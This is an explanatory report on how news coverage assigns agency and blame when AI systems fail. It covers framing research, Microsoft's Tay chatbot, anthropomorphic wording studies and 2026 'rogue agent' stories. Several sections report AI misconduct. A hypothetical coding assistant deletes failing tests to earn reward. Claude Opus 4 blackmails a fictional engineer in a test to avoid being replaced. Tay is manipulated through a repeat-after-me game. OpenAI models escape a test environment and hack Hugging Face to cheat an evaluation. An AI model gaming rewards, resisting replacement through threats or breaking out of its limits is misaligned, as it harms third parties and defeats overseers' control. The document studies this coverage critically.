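# How News Coverage Attributes Agency and Blame in AI Failure Stories

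## Framing, agency and blame, shown on Microsoft's Tay chatbot

Media researchers study how news reports assign agency (who acted) and blame (who was at fault) when an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm or behaves in a way nobody wanted. Assigning them is harder than in most accident reporting. When a chatbot posts abuse, several parties could be responsible: the developer that built it, often a separate deployer (the organisation that put it to use), and the users whose messages it answers. Reporters can also easily write about the chatbot as another person in the story, because it produces sentences.

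Three accounts recur in news stories about AI failures. In the first, the system is at fault because it changes, rebels or "goes rogue". In the second, the fault lies with the users or staff who prompted, operated or altered it. In the third, the company is at fault for neglecting a precaution it should have taken. The accounts often agree on the facts and differ only in which facts come first. Wording also helps assign agency. "The chatbot posted insults" is agentive wording, which makes the system the doer, while "the chatbot decided to insult people" is mentalistic wording, which also gives it a state of mind. Mentalistic wording is a form of anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human traits to something nonhuman. Researchers have counted such phrases and run experiments with people who read them, and much of that work builds on the concept of the frame, which comes from older studies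 of political news.

### News frames

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting parts of "a perceived reality" and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, when writing or speaking about it. A frame can define a problem, name a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though it need not do all four. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it identified certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side. A single sentence can do several of these things.

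What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers described that option as "400 people will die", which is equally accurate, only 22 per cent chose it.

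Two of Entman's cautions apply to AI stories. Finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers, because they bring their own ideas to what they read. A journalist can also follow every rule of objectivity, including quoting the other side, and still let one frame dominate, because scattered opposing facts do not form a competing account.

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic from thematic news stories. An episodic story presents an issue through "individual instances or specific events" (Iyengar, quoted in Springer and Harwood, 2023), while a thematic story gives background and tends to use statistics. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) illustrates the difference with American health care. In the episodic example, a 22-year-old man from Camden, New Jersey, who has gone most of his life without insurance, describes his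 trips to the emergency room. The thematic example is about a report on falling insurance coverage and rising premiums across New Hampshire.

In his 1991 book on television, *Is Anyone Responsible?*, Iyengar used content analysis and field experiments to test how episodic and thematic stories affect viewers, on subjects including crime, terrorism, unemployment and the Iran-Contra affair. Episodic coverage led viewers to individualistic explanations. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) wrote that, for poverty and terrorism, it led them to assign responsibility to private actors and less of it to government. The FrameWorks Institute interprets the book as showing that thematic coverage makes people more likely to see an issue as a matter for public policy.

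A news story about one chatbot's failure online is highly episodic. Iyengar tested no stories about software, so applying his findings on poverty to chatbots is an analogy. If the analogy holds, the audience for such a story should blame the bot and whoever provoked it, and think less about how companies test and release their products.

### Responsibility and misalignment

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things: who caused the harm, who deserves moral blame for it, whom a court could punish or order to pay, or who is now expected to put the matter right. Moral blame usually requires bad intent or carelessness. Media researchers call the duty to put things right treatment responsibility. The answers to these four questions often differ. A police marksman who shoots a gunman in reasonable self-defence has caused a death, but is not legally liable for it. A landlord has to mend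 a roof damaged by a storm, even though the damage was nobody's fault.

Blame is even harder to assign when software learns from its surroundings. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people who cannot predict what a learning machine will do cannot be held responsible for what it does. He called this a responsibility gap. In *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) close this gap by separating responsibility from accountability. They argue that everyone who shaped a chatbot's behaviour, including users, shares responsibility for it. But only the people who designed the chatbot and released it to the public are accountable, which means they must answer for what happened and prevent the next failure.

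Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests, and the assistant learns to delete the tests that fail. Nobody asked for that, but the assistant did not malfunction, because deleting those tests earned the reward. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which a system does what a person with bad intentions wants. Calling a failure misalignment does not settle who is to blame, since one might still fault the company for choosing a careless reward.

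### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Neff and Nagy (2016) recount in *Talking to Bots* that the chatbot drew on the technology behind XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with 20 million registered users, mostly on Chinese social media. Microsoft gave Tay the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24, referred to it as "she", and trained it partly on the repartee of improvisational comedians. The company also intended Tay to learn from the people it talked to, and promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

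Twitter users soon steered the conversation to race and politics. In NPR's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016), the BuzzFeed reporter Alex Kantrowitz explained that Microsoft had programmed a repeat-after-me game, and that people who could not draw a bigoted answer out of Tay told it to repeat their own words. Users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots and tips on how to do it. Other users sent Tay pictures, which it could comment on, and got remarks about Hitler back. Tay posted Holocaust denial and calls for genocide, and it insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had already targeted.

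Microsoft took Tay offline after sixteen hours and more than 93,000 tweets. On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology. Tay reappeared on 30 March, misbehaved again, and Microsoft withdrew it for good. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, calls the return accidental, but Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues write that Microsoft launched a renewed version. The difference matters for blame because a relaunch would have been a decision to expose the public to Tay again.

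Tay's failure was partly misuse and partly something closer to misalignment. Microsoft wanted playful chat and did not intend Tay to post Nazi slogans. But the repeat-after-me game worked as its programmers had built it, and the people who used it to produce such slogans were misusing a badly guarded product. Tay's learning comes closer to misalignment, because Microsoft set it up to hold people's attention and learn from whoever talked to it, and the most persistent users wanted to shock.

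### Three versions of one day

The simplest headlines made Tay the subject of a verb of change. Examples are Nextgov's *Microsoft's Chatbot Became a Racist Jerk After Less Than a Day* (2016) and Ingram's Fortune article *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016), whose headline continues "Until it Turned into a Racist". "Became" and "turned into" describe a change without giving its cause. Readers learn that Tay was Microsoft's product and that it became racist, and Nextgov's headline adds how quickly. Both omit the users' messages, the repeat-after-me game and any decision by Microsoft.

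The articles give a fuller account than their headlines. Nextgov's opening lines point to the humans Tay interacted with, who "really weren't so cool". Ingram reported that Tay repeated users' statements by design, apparently with no automated filter even for racist labels. He also gave a sentence or two of thematic context, noting that Gawker Media had got a Coca-Cola bot to retweet passages of *Mein Kampf* the year before. His article therefore contained material for blaming Microsoft, but it appeared some way below a headline that blamed only the bot, which fits Entman's point about scattered facts well.

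Other outlets made users the grammatical subject. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) presents the bot as a pupil under bad influence and calls it "innocent" in the first line. NPR's interview included all three accounts. In its title, trolls turn a computer into a Nazi. The presenter then said that Tay "developed a mind of her own - sort of". After describing the game, Kantrowitz drew two lessons, that some people on Twitter are terrible and that filters are needed.

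Microsoft's explanation shifted blame towards users in stages. The company first said, as Ingram quoted it, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The Verge's version of the statement added that the responses were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". A spokesperson then told BuzzFeed News of "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016) quoted this right after observing that Tay apparently lacked the usual block on words such as "Hitler". In his later apology, Lee described "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who "exploited a vulnerability in Tay".

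Attack, exploit and vulnerability are words from computer security, and they make the company resemble the victim of a break-in. They convey the important fact that people organised to do this, but they leave out the mechanism. PCWorld noted that Lee did not explain how the attack worked, though many people suspected the repeat-after-me command. If he had explained it, readers would have seen that at least part of the "vulnerability" was a feature Microsoft had written. Ananny and Hudson (2025), in *Oops?*, argue that technical errors show who has the power to diagnose a failure and assign responsibility for it. Only Microsoft could inspect Tay's program, while outsiders could read its tweets.

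In his apology, Lee also admitted "a critical oversight" and wrote, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time." He attributed the harm to the users and accepted fault for the company only for failing to foresee one particular trick. Journalists could emphasize either part. TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown* put the admission in its headline. BBC's *Tay* reported the apology, then said that Tay's views came from "nurture, not nature", and that people on the internet can be cruel.

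The critics acknowledged the abusive users but treated their behavior as something Microsoft should have planned for. Sinders (2016), who tested and designed chatbot software for a living, wrote *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* the day after the launch. She explained that a bot of this type learns from the frequency and kind of questions it gets, so a flood of racist questions will make it more racist unless the designers set limits. People always push a new device until it breaks, often for fun. Microsoft evidently knew how to set limits, because it had prepared responses for Tay about Eric Garner, a Black man who died at the hands of New York police in 2014. It had prepared none about rape, domestic violence or Gamergate. If people can teach a bot racism, Sinders concluded, "that's a design flaw".

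In Ingram's article, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar listed possible precautions: a blacklist of terms, a narrower range of replies, or human moderators for the first few days. In Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, he pointed to nearly two decades of similar online pranks, up to the public vote that chose the name Boaty McBoatface for a British research ship. This version of the story also omits most of the blame due to the people who set out to fill a public account with Nazi slogans. Sinders, for example, attributed people's testing of the chatbot to human nature.

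The general kind of abuse Tay received was predictable, and a crude word filter would have stopped a good deal of it, though Microsoft may well not have predicted the exact trick. Lee wrote that the company had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse, and it had long experience running XiaoIce for a very large public. This is a real but weak defence, because that experience came from other platforms in another country, Twitter's harassment problem was notorious, and the Coca-Cola episode was only a year old. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016) similarly concluded that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", but she credited the company with taking responsibility for its mistake. She contrasted it with Tony Veale, a fellow researcher who had told a symposium that anyone who thought him responsible for his Twitter bots did not understand agency.

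### Studies of the reaction and the coverage

Gina Neff and Peter Nagy studied how the public explained Tay. They collected 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 under hashtags such as #taytweets. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and then compared their interpretations to catch anything either had missed.

Neff and Nagy found two themes. In one, Tay was a naive and vulnerable victim whose tweets reflected badly on humanity, Twitter or millennials. One user asked why Microsoft should apologise when it had only held up a mirror. In the other, Tay was a threat, and people referred to Skynet and Ultron, the murderous machines of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The blame therefore fell either on people, seen as having strong agency but weak morals, or on technology out of control. Neff and Nagy found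 neither explanation satisfying.

Ordinary corporate carelessness is not one of the themes, which is odd given how many designers and journalists were complaining about it that same week. This may be because Neff and Nagy kept tweets that referred to Tay's actions and personality, so tweets criticizing Microsoft's testing were less likely to be included than tweets treating Tay as a character. They also give no count for either theme, so the study shows that people talked about Tay in both ways, but not how common each was.

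Neff and Nagy's own proposal is "symbiotic agency", which extends to software the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of "proxy agency", getting things done through other people. In their account, users acted through Tay, and what Tay produced depended on the users. Their best evidence is that functionally similar code stayed sociable in China, as XiaoIce, and turned abusive on Twitter, as Tay. This shows that the code alone did not determine the result. It helps much less with blame, because one person will conclude that American Twitter users were at fault and another that Microsoft should have noticed it was moving to a more hostile environment.

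Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues studied how the press, rather than the public, assigned blame for Tay. Three coders classified 56 stories from thirteen Spanish- and English-language outlets, with high agreement. Forty per cent of the stories named Twitter users as responsible and 17 per cent named Microsoft. A third gave the cause as an orchestrated attack, 18 per cent as the interaction between people and software, and 14 per cent as a failure in Tay's machine-learning code. The researchers conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's version of events. They point out that 21 per cent of the stories repeated remarks on the future of AI by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and that the company's annual developer conference took place in the same period.

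That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the numbers. Users really had organised, so a reporter could have reached that version without Lee's help. The sample is small, and the researchers chose outlets by their readership or standing in Spain and by how much they had published on Tay. They also give the collection period as April to November 2016, which, taken literally, leaves out the first week and its headlines. Still, the pattern agrees with what others have found about AI reporting in general. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British coverage in which a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

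The coders also recorded whom each story presented as the victim. In a third of the stories it was Tay, portrayed as a human being or a "baby robot" that abusers had harmed. In 12 per cent it was the women and minorities whom Tay's tweets insulted. None of the 56 stories raised a legal question.

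## How wording makes a system, a person or a company the actor

The coders who classified the Tay stories judged whole articles. A headline has room for little more than one clause, but the grammar of that clause already suggests who acted. In English, the choice of subject matters most. Readers take the subof an active verb such as "delete" to be whoever did the deleting, a role that linguists call the agent. *AnthroSet* (Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer, 2025) lists the properties of a typical agent: it is sentient, acts from its own will, moves, causes an event or a change, and exists independently of that event. Many agents lack some of these properties. A storm can flood a town, for example, but it has no will. When "the chatbot" is the subject where a person usually would be, though, readers may well assume that it has the missing properties.

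A writer can also move the doer or leave it out. "The chatbot deleted the files" can become "the files were deleted by the chatbot", which still names the doer, or "the files were deleted", which does not. Even the shorter version implies that somebody or something deleted them, so a reader may wonder who or what did. Readers are much less likely to wonder when the verb is "vanish" or "crash", because files that vanish seem to do so by themselves. "The data was lost" is somewhere in between, because it is passive, but people usually lose things by accident, and few readers will look for the person who lost the data. War reporters face the same choices. *Framing attributions*, a study of reports by Al Jazeera, the BBC and CNN, contrasts "20 killed in Kharkiv strike by Russia" with "20 killed in Kharkiv" and "20 dead in strike".

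Wording that attributes a mind to a system usually makes the system the subject of a verb such as "decided", "lied" or "panicked", but the subject can also be people. Lonke and colleagues give the example "The developers tricked the system into believing the lies", which makes the developers the actors but still implies that the system can hold beliefs. In The Verge's headline about Tay, Twitter similarly "taught" the bot. Words for mental lapses also suggest a mind. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* gives the example of "ignore", which implies that the system could have paid attention.

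A writer can use a noun to report an event without naming who caused it. "Data loss", for example, leaves out who lost the data. "Hallucination" is the usual word for a falsehood produced by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which generates text by predicting likely words. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, object that these models have no senses, so the metaphor does not explain why the errors occur. Fortune (2026) observed that systems that get simple questions wrong are now said to "hallucinate" where they might have been said to "malfunction". The newer word makes the error sound like something that happens to a patient, rather than a fault that customers expect the manufacturer to repair.

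### One incident in five headlines

Suppose that a hotel chain buys an AI assistant from a software company and connects it to the live bookings system. An employee tells the assistant to remove duplicate records. It removes them, and 4,000 genuine bookings too. Nobody at the chain had made a backup. An editor could put any of these headlines on the story:

| Headline | Wording | What it implies |
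|---|---|---|
| AI assistant deletes 4,000 hotel bookings | The system is the subject of an active verb | The software did it. The employee's instruction and the missing backup are out of sight. |
| Hotel chain deletes 4,000 bookings with AI assistant | The company is the subject and the system its instrument | The chain did it, and should answer for its choice of tool. |
| 4,000 hotel bookings deleted | Passive, with no doer | Somebody or something deleted them, and readers can supply a culprit of their own. |
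| AI assistant panics and deletes 4,000 hotel bookings | A verb of feeling | The software has nerves, and lost them. |
| AI hallucination wipes out 4,000 hotel bookings | A noun is the subject | A condition of the software caused the loss, and nobody acted at all. |

Replacing "deleted" with "vanish" would remove even the hint that someone or something acted. Replacing "Hotel chain" with "Trainee" would shift the blame to the employee, whose instruction was reasonable. Even the neutral-looking "assistant" is a human job title, and Lonke and colleagues count such titles as human-like wording.

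The missing backup does not fit easily into any of these headlines. The assistant deleted the bookings at a particular moment, while the chain's worst mistake was failing to set up a backup, perhaps months earlier. News is mostly about events, so headlines tend to make the system the subject of an active verb. Describing the neglect takes a longer headline, such as "Hotel chain gave AI assistant free run of bookings with no backup". "AI assistant deletes 4,000 hotel bookings" is still accurate about the immediate cause, and it misleads only readers who assume that whatever caused the harm must also be at fault.

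The company that built the assistant appears in none of the five. A writer can bring a developer in with a possessive, as Newsweek did in January 2026. People were then using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and underage girls without their consent. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* quotes the headline, "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". Musk's name is there, but the wording has the chatbot both generate the image and apologise, although it is hard to see how a chatbot could make good on an apology. The headline omits the people who asked for such images and xAI, which was in charge of the safeguards.

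### Scoring sentences by their pronouns

Reading thousands of articles for such wording is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the work. The program that several of them have used on news is AnthroScore. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, built it on the fact that English uses "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things. The program finds a sentence that mentions the system, blanks out the mention, and has the language model RoBERTa estimate which words would fit the gap. It adds up the probabilities of the human pronouns, does the same for the non-human ones, and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio:

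$$A = \ln \frac{P(\text{human pronouns})}{P(\text{non-human pronouns})}$$

The probabilities in this example are invented. If RoBERTa gives the human pronouns a combined probability of 0.60 and the non-human ones 0.05 in "The assistant panicked and deleted the bookings", the ratio is 12 and the score is ln 12, or about 2.5. If the probabilities for "The hotel chain uses the assistant to sort bookings" are 0.02 and 0.40, the ratio is 0.05 and the score is about −3.0. A score of 0 means that both kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds in favour of a human pronoun by about 2.7. A text's score is the average over its sentences. For these two it would be about −0.26, so the average alone would not show that the first sentence scored high.

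Cheng and colleagues scored how human-like the wording was in the abstracts of about 600,000 papers, mostly in computer science and statistics, and in the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited such papers. The news scored higher than the abstracts in all ten of the largest fields. In news, verbs typical of high-scoring sentences included "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool", while "use", "build" and "develop" were typical of low-scoring ones. This fits the grammar, since software is the ​object when people use or build it and the subject when it beats or fools somebody. Human-like wording was still the exception. The average score in a random sample of sentences was −3.28, meaning a non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely as a human one. The abstracts' scores rose over fifteen years, but the news headlines showed no significant rise.

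AnthroScore measures how human a system seems, not who acted. "The assistant deleted the bookings" could well get a low score, because "it deleted the bookings" is ordinary English, even though the assistant is the only actor in the sentence. Sentences that deny a system has human qualities can also score high. Cheng and colleagues include a news sentence about how large language models "don't actually think" among their high-scoring examples.

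Other researchers' tests of AnthroScore have produced worse results. Lonke and colleagues ran the program on 600 hand-labelled passages from research abstracts. It detected about 11 per cent of the phrases that gave a system a human role, such as "AI coach", and 2 per cent of those that gave it a human faculty, such as "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities". It misses most of them because it blanks out the whole phrase, including the words that make it human-like. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, compared AnthroScore with their own hand coding of abstracts and found a correlation of only 0.19. Both tests used scientific prose, and the program may do better on news, where more of the human-like wording is probably in the verbs, which it does not blank out.

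### Parsing and hand coding

Parsing gets closer to identifying agency. A parser is a program that labels the subject, verb and object of a sentence, so researchers can use one to extract every sentence whose subject is a language model. They then need to read those sentences, because a grammatical subject doesn't always do anything. "ChatGPT is popular" only describes ChatGPT, while "ChatGPT wrote the essay" presents it as acting and "ChatGPT thinks the essay is good" presents it as having a mind.

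Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, started from 18,032 English-language articles about AI published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia and North America. A keyword search narrowed these to 1,631 articles (about 9 per cent) that were mainly about language models, in which a parser found 2,188 sentences with a language model as the subject. Coders then judged whether each sentence presented the model as an actor and, with the help of a dictionary of words for mental states, whether it also described it as having a mind. Their agreement was respectable for a subject so hard to define, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 for the first judgement and 0.78 for the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

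Of the 1,631 articles, 742 (45.5 per cent) presented a language model as agentive and 144 (8.8 per cent) as mentalistic. The mentalistic articles are only 0.8 per cent of all 18,032 articles, so either percentage is easy to misuse without its denominator. The coders found no wording that credited a model with emotions or experiences. Agentive wording was about five times as common as mentalistic wording, although critics of AI coverage tend to worry most about verbs such as "thinks". "ChatGPT wrote" leaves out the company just as "ChatGPT thinks" does.

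Mentalistic wording was more common than expected in the New York Times, Singapore's Straits Times and the news agency AFP. Its frequency did not differ significantly between regions (p = 0.75), although Asian outlets wrote more about education and business uses, and European ones more about politics and risk. House style could explain the differences between outlets, as could a few reporters who favor vivid verbs. AFP's wording matters most of the three because other outlets buy and reprint its copy.

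Nguyen and Wischnewski also argue that human-like wording is not always hype. Some of the articles repeated companies' claims uncritically, and others used such wording as routine shorthand. But some used it to attack, for instance by calling chatbots "bullshitters", meaning people who talk without caring whether what they say is true. Applying the word to ChatGPT treats it as a kind of person but also warns readers not to trust it, so an article can be full of human-like wording and still be hostile to the product. The wording is less useful for showing who is to blame, because "chatbots are bullshitters" still leaves out the company that sells the unreliable product. Only 6.19 per cent of the sentences with a language model as subject, or about 135, used a negation to explicitly deny that the model had agency.

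### Why the counts differ

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used frame semantics, in which a "frame" is a type of situation with roles to fill, a much narrower idea than Entman's. The Statement frame has a Speaker, for example, and the Awareness frame has a Cognizer, who is aware of something. They used software to label the frames in 49,120 sentences about AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They then counted the sentences in which AI itself filled a role such as Speaker or Cognizer.

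The share of sentences that gave AI a human-like role fell from 3.22 per cent before ChatGPT's launch to 2.33 per cent after it. One reason is that more than a fifth of the earlier sentences used a cliché popular in 2022, when image generators were new and celebrity pages ran pictures of what "AI thinks" a star will look like at 70. Another reason may be that the method matched only the word "AI" in these roles, so a sentence saying that ChatGPT had lied would not count. When Ryazanov and colleagues looked at ChatGPT separately, its most common roles mostly involved communication. The number of such sentences about AI still rose from 190 to 1,011 because coverage grew so much, and ordinary news readers met them far more often.

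Two coders then read samples of these sentences and agreed on only 65 per cent of the earlier ones and 59.5 per cent of the later ones. The coder with a computer science background tended to see established technical terms, like "machine learning", where the social scientist saw human-like language. News readers presumably disagree at least as much.

Human-like wording looks more common when a study counts articles than when it counts sentences. The difference is clearest in the small news sample that Shardlow and colleagues coded by hand, 49 articles from the BBC, the New York Times and the Register in May and June 2023. Some human-like wording appeared in 88 per cent of the articles, but of the 756 sentences that made a claim, 75.5 per cent had none, 17.2 per cent were ambiguous ("the model learnt") and 7.3 per cent were explicit. Studies also define the categories differently. Shardlow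 and colleagues treat "the model writes" as explicitly human-like, while Nguyen and Wischnewski's scheme would probably make it agentive only. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who teach English at Iowa State University, were surprised to find that news writing did not typically describe AI in human terms, News From The States reported. But they judged each verb in context and did not always count "learns" as human-like.

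News articles humanise language models less than social media posts do. Zhou and colleagues applied AnthroScore to material about language models in health from December 2022 to December 2024, including 2,254 news articles. The middle half of the scores was below zero in every channel, but scores ranged most widely on TikTok and Reddit, where posts included lines such as "my chatbot cares about me". In a master's thesis, *Tracing the Humanisation of AI* (2025), de Haan compared 23,000 news articles with 3.4 million tweets and reached a similar conclusion. Twitter users were much more likely than news writers to say that ChatGPT knows, says or thinks, and when they used a gendered pronoun for it, the pronoun was usually male.

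News articles use more human-like wording than research papers do, as Cheng and colleagues found, but scientists are using more of it too. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) uses a simplified AnthroScore that checks only whether an abstract has at least one sentence scoring above zero. The share of abstracts with such a sentence rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024, and among papers on language models it reached 48 per cent. A reporter who copies a paper's verbs may therefore copy its anthropomorphism too.

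None of these methods detects a doer that the text leaves out. *When Algorithms 'Think'* (Verwilghen, 2025), another master's thesis, tested both parsing and AnthroScore on news articles. Parsing picked up wording that presents the system as an active doer, and AnthroScore picked up subtler metaphors. Both need a sentence that mentions the system, so they would miss "4,000 hotel bookings deleted". Nor would they detect that "AI assistant deletes 4,000 hotel bookings" omits the hotel chain. To find such omissions, researchers have to code whom a story holds responsible, as the study of Tay's press coverage did.

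An article can also leave out the decision-makers entirely without using human-like verbs for AI. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between 2020 and 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics had assumed, but the coverage repeatedly treated AI's impact as unavoidable. Treating it this way leaves out the people who decided to release AI. Magalhães argues that this served the big technology companies.

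### The "rogue" stories of 2026

Nguyen and Wischnewski's corpus ends in 2024, before the "rogue agent" stories of 2026. Cal Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* dates those stories to July, when an OpenAI system taking a cybersecurity test hacked into another company's server to get the answers. "Going rogue" implies that the system used to obey and then chose to stop, which poorly describes software that was still trying to pass its test. Fortune noted that by August models were also said to "escape". It considers such language convenient for AI companies, because a public that sees the systems as autonomous will hold people less responsible for them. That depends on the wording changing readers' views, and in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that it had little immediate effect on the opinions of 815 people.

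Nobody seems to have published a count of the wording in these newer stories. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* came out in February 2026, before the wave began. It sorts incidents into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, but does not classify the wording of the coverage. The older percentages are probably too low for coverage of failures. They come from AI news in general, much of it about products, business and education, and reporters have more need to name a culprit when something goes wrong than when a product launches.

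## Stories in which the AI system turns bad

"Rogue" stories tend to develop in the same way. An AI system does something its developer did not expect, often during a test. The developer or an outside researcher publishes an account that makes the system the subject of active verbs but also describes its task, its permissions and the test conditions. A reporter condenses the account, and an editor condenses the report into a headline. The task and the conditions are usually cut first because they take longer to explain than what the system did.

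In an early case, in February 2023, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose spent two hours talking to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, whose internal code name was Sydney. He asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the side of a personality that people hide. The chatbot later declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roose told readers that he had pushed it, and the Times published the transcript, but many of the stories that followed were still about Sydney's feelings. A newsletter essay, *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, argues that these stories crowded out the question of whether Microsoft had tested the product properly. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the chatbot and soon limited their length.

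### The Claude blackmail test

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In one fictional test scenario, Anthropic's testers told the model to act as an assistant at a company and to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Even when the emails said the new system shared Claude's values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs.

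Anthropic explained that it had built the scenario to leave only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had more options, it tended to email pleas to the people in charge. The engineer was fictional, so no real person received a threat.

TechCrunch's headline, "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", names the company but reads as if this happens whenever Anthropic's engineers try to shut the model down. It omits that the engineers were fictional. The BBC's "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" is more accurate, because "if told" suggests an experiment and "resorts to" suggests a lack of alternatives, but it leaves out Anthropic and the planted emails about an affair. Fortune's headline puts the threat in the past tense and includes an engineer, an affair and a motive, so it reads like a report of a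 real event. None of the three headlines mentions that the testers had removed the model's other options, although the TechCrunch and BBC articles both explain this further down.

The 84 per cent figure is therefore the rate at which Claude resorted to blackmail in a scenario designed to elicit it, and does not measure how often customers would meet such behaviour. In June 2025 Anthropic published similar experiments on 16 models, in which models from every developer blackmailed someone or leaked secrets in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it had stated that the situation was real (55 per cent of runs) than when it had stated that it was a test (6.5 per cent). Anthropic knew of no case in actual use. The headlines about Claude presented a weakness found in models from every developer tested as the bad character of one model.

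### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out long tasks by itself. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

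OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit weaknesses in software. To find the limit of their ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such requests and left off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and broke in to get them. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

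OpenAI titled its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title doesn't identify who hacked whom, but in the text the models carry out nearly all the actions. They "identified", "inferred" and "exploited", they were "hyperfocused", and they looked for information they could use "to cheat the evaluation". Some of these verbs describe mental processes. But OpenAI also mentioned the task, the reduced safeguards and the isolated environment, and it never used the word "rogue".

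Many news organisations attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI, although its blog post didn't use it. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, repeats the claim in its first sentence. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) attributes the claim to OpenAI's blog post and links to the post. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, also reported OpenAI as saying that an agent "went rogue", though it immediately added "during a security test". These reporters had summarised the post in their own word, and attributing it to OpenAI made it look like an admission. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* argues that journalists borrow the companies' own human-like language. That explains "cheat" in the Hugging Face stories, but "rogue" seems to have come from the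 newsrooms.

Most of these headlines have OpenAI as their grammatical subject, so the usual complaint that such stories hide the company is not quite right. But OpenAI only "says" or "admits" things, while its models "went rogue" and "hacked". This presents the company as the source of the news and the models as the culprits. None of these headlines mentions that OpenAI also chose the task and reduced the safeguards. The word "blamed" in the Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) at least raises the possibility that the company was shifting responsibility. In the version of the story that NPR carried, OpenAI said that two models "were responsible" for the attack. That is true if "responsible" means that they caused it, but much more doubtful if it means that they deserve the blame.

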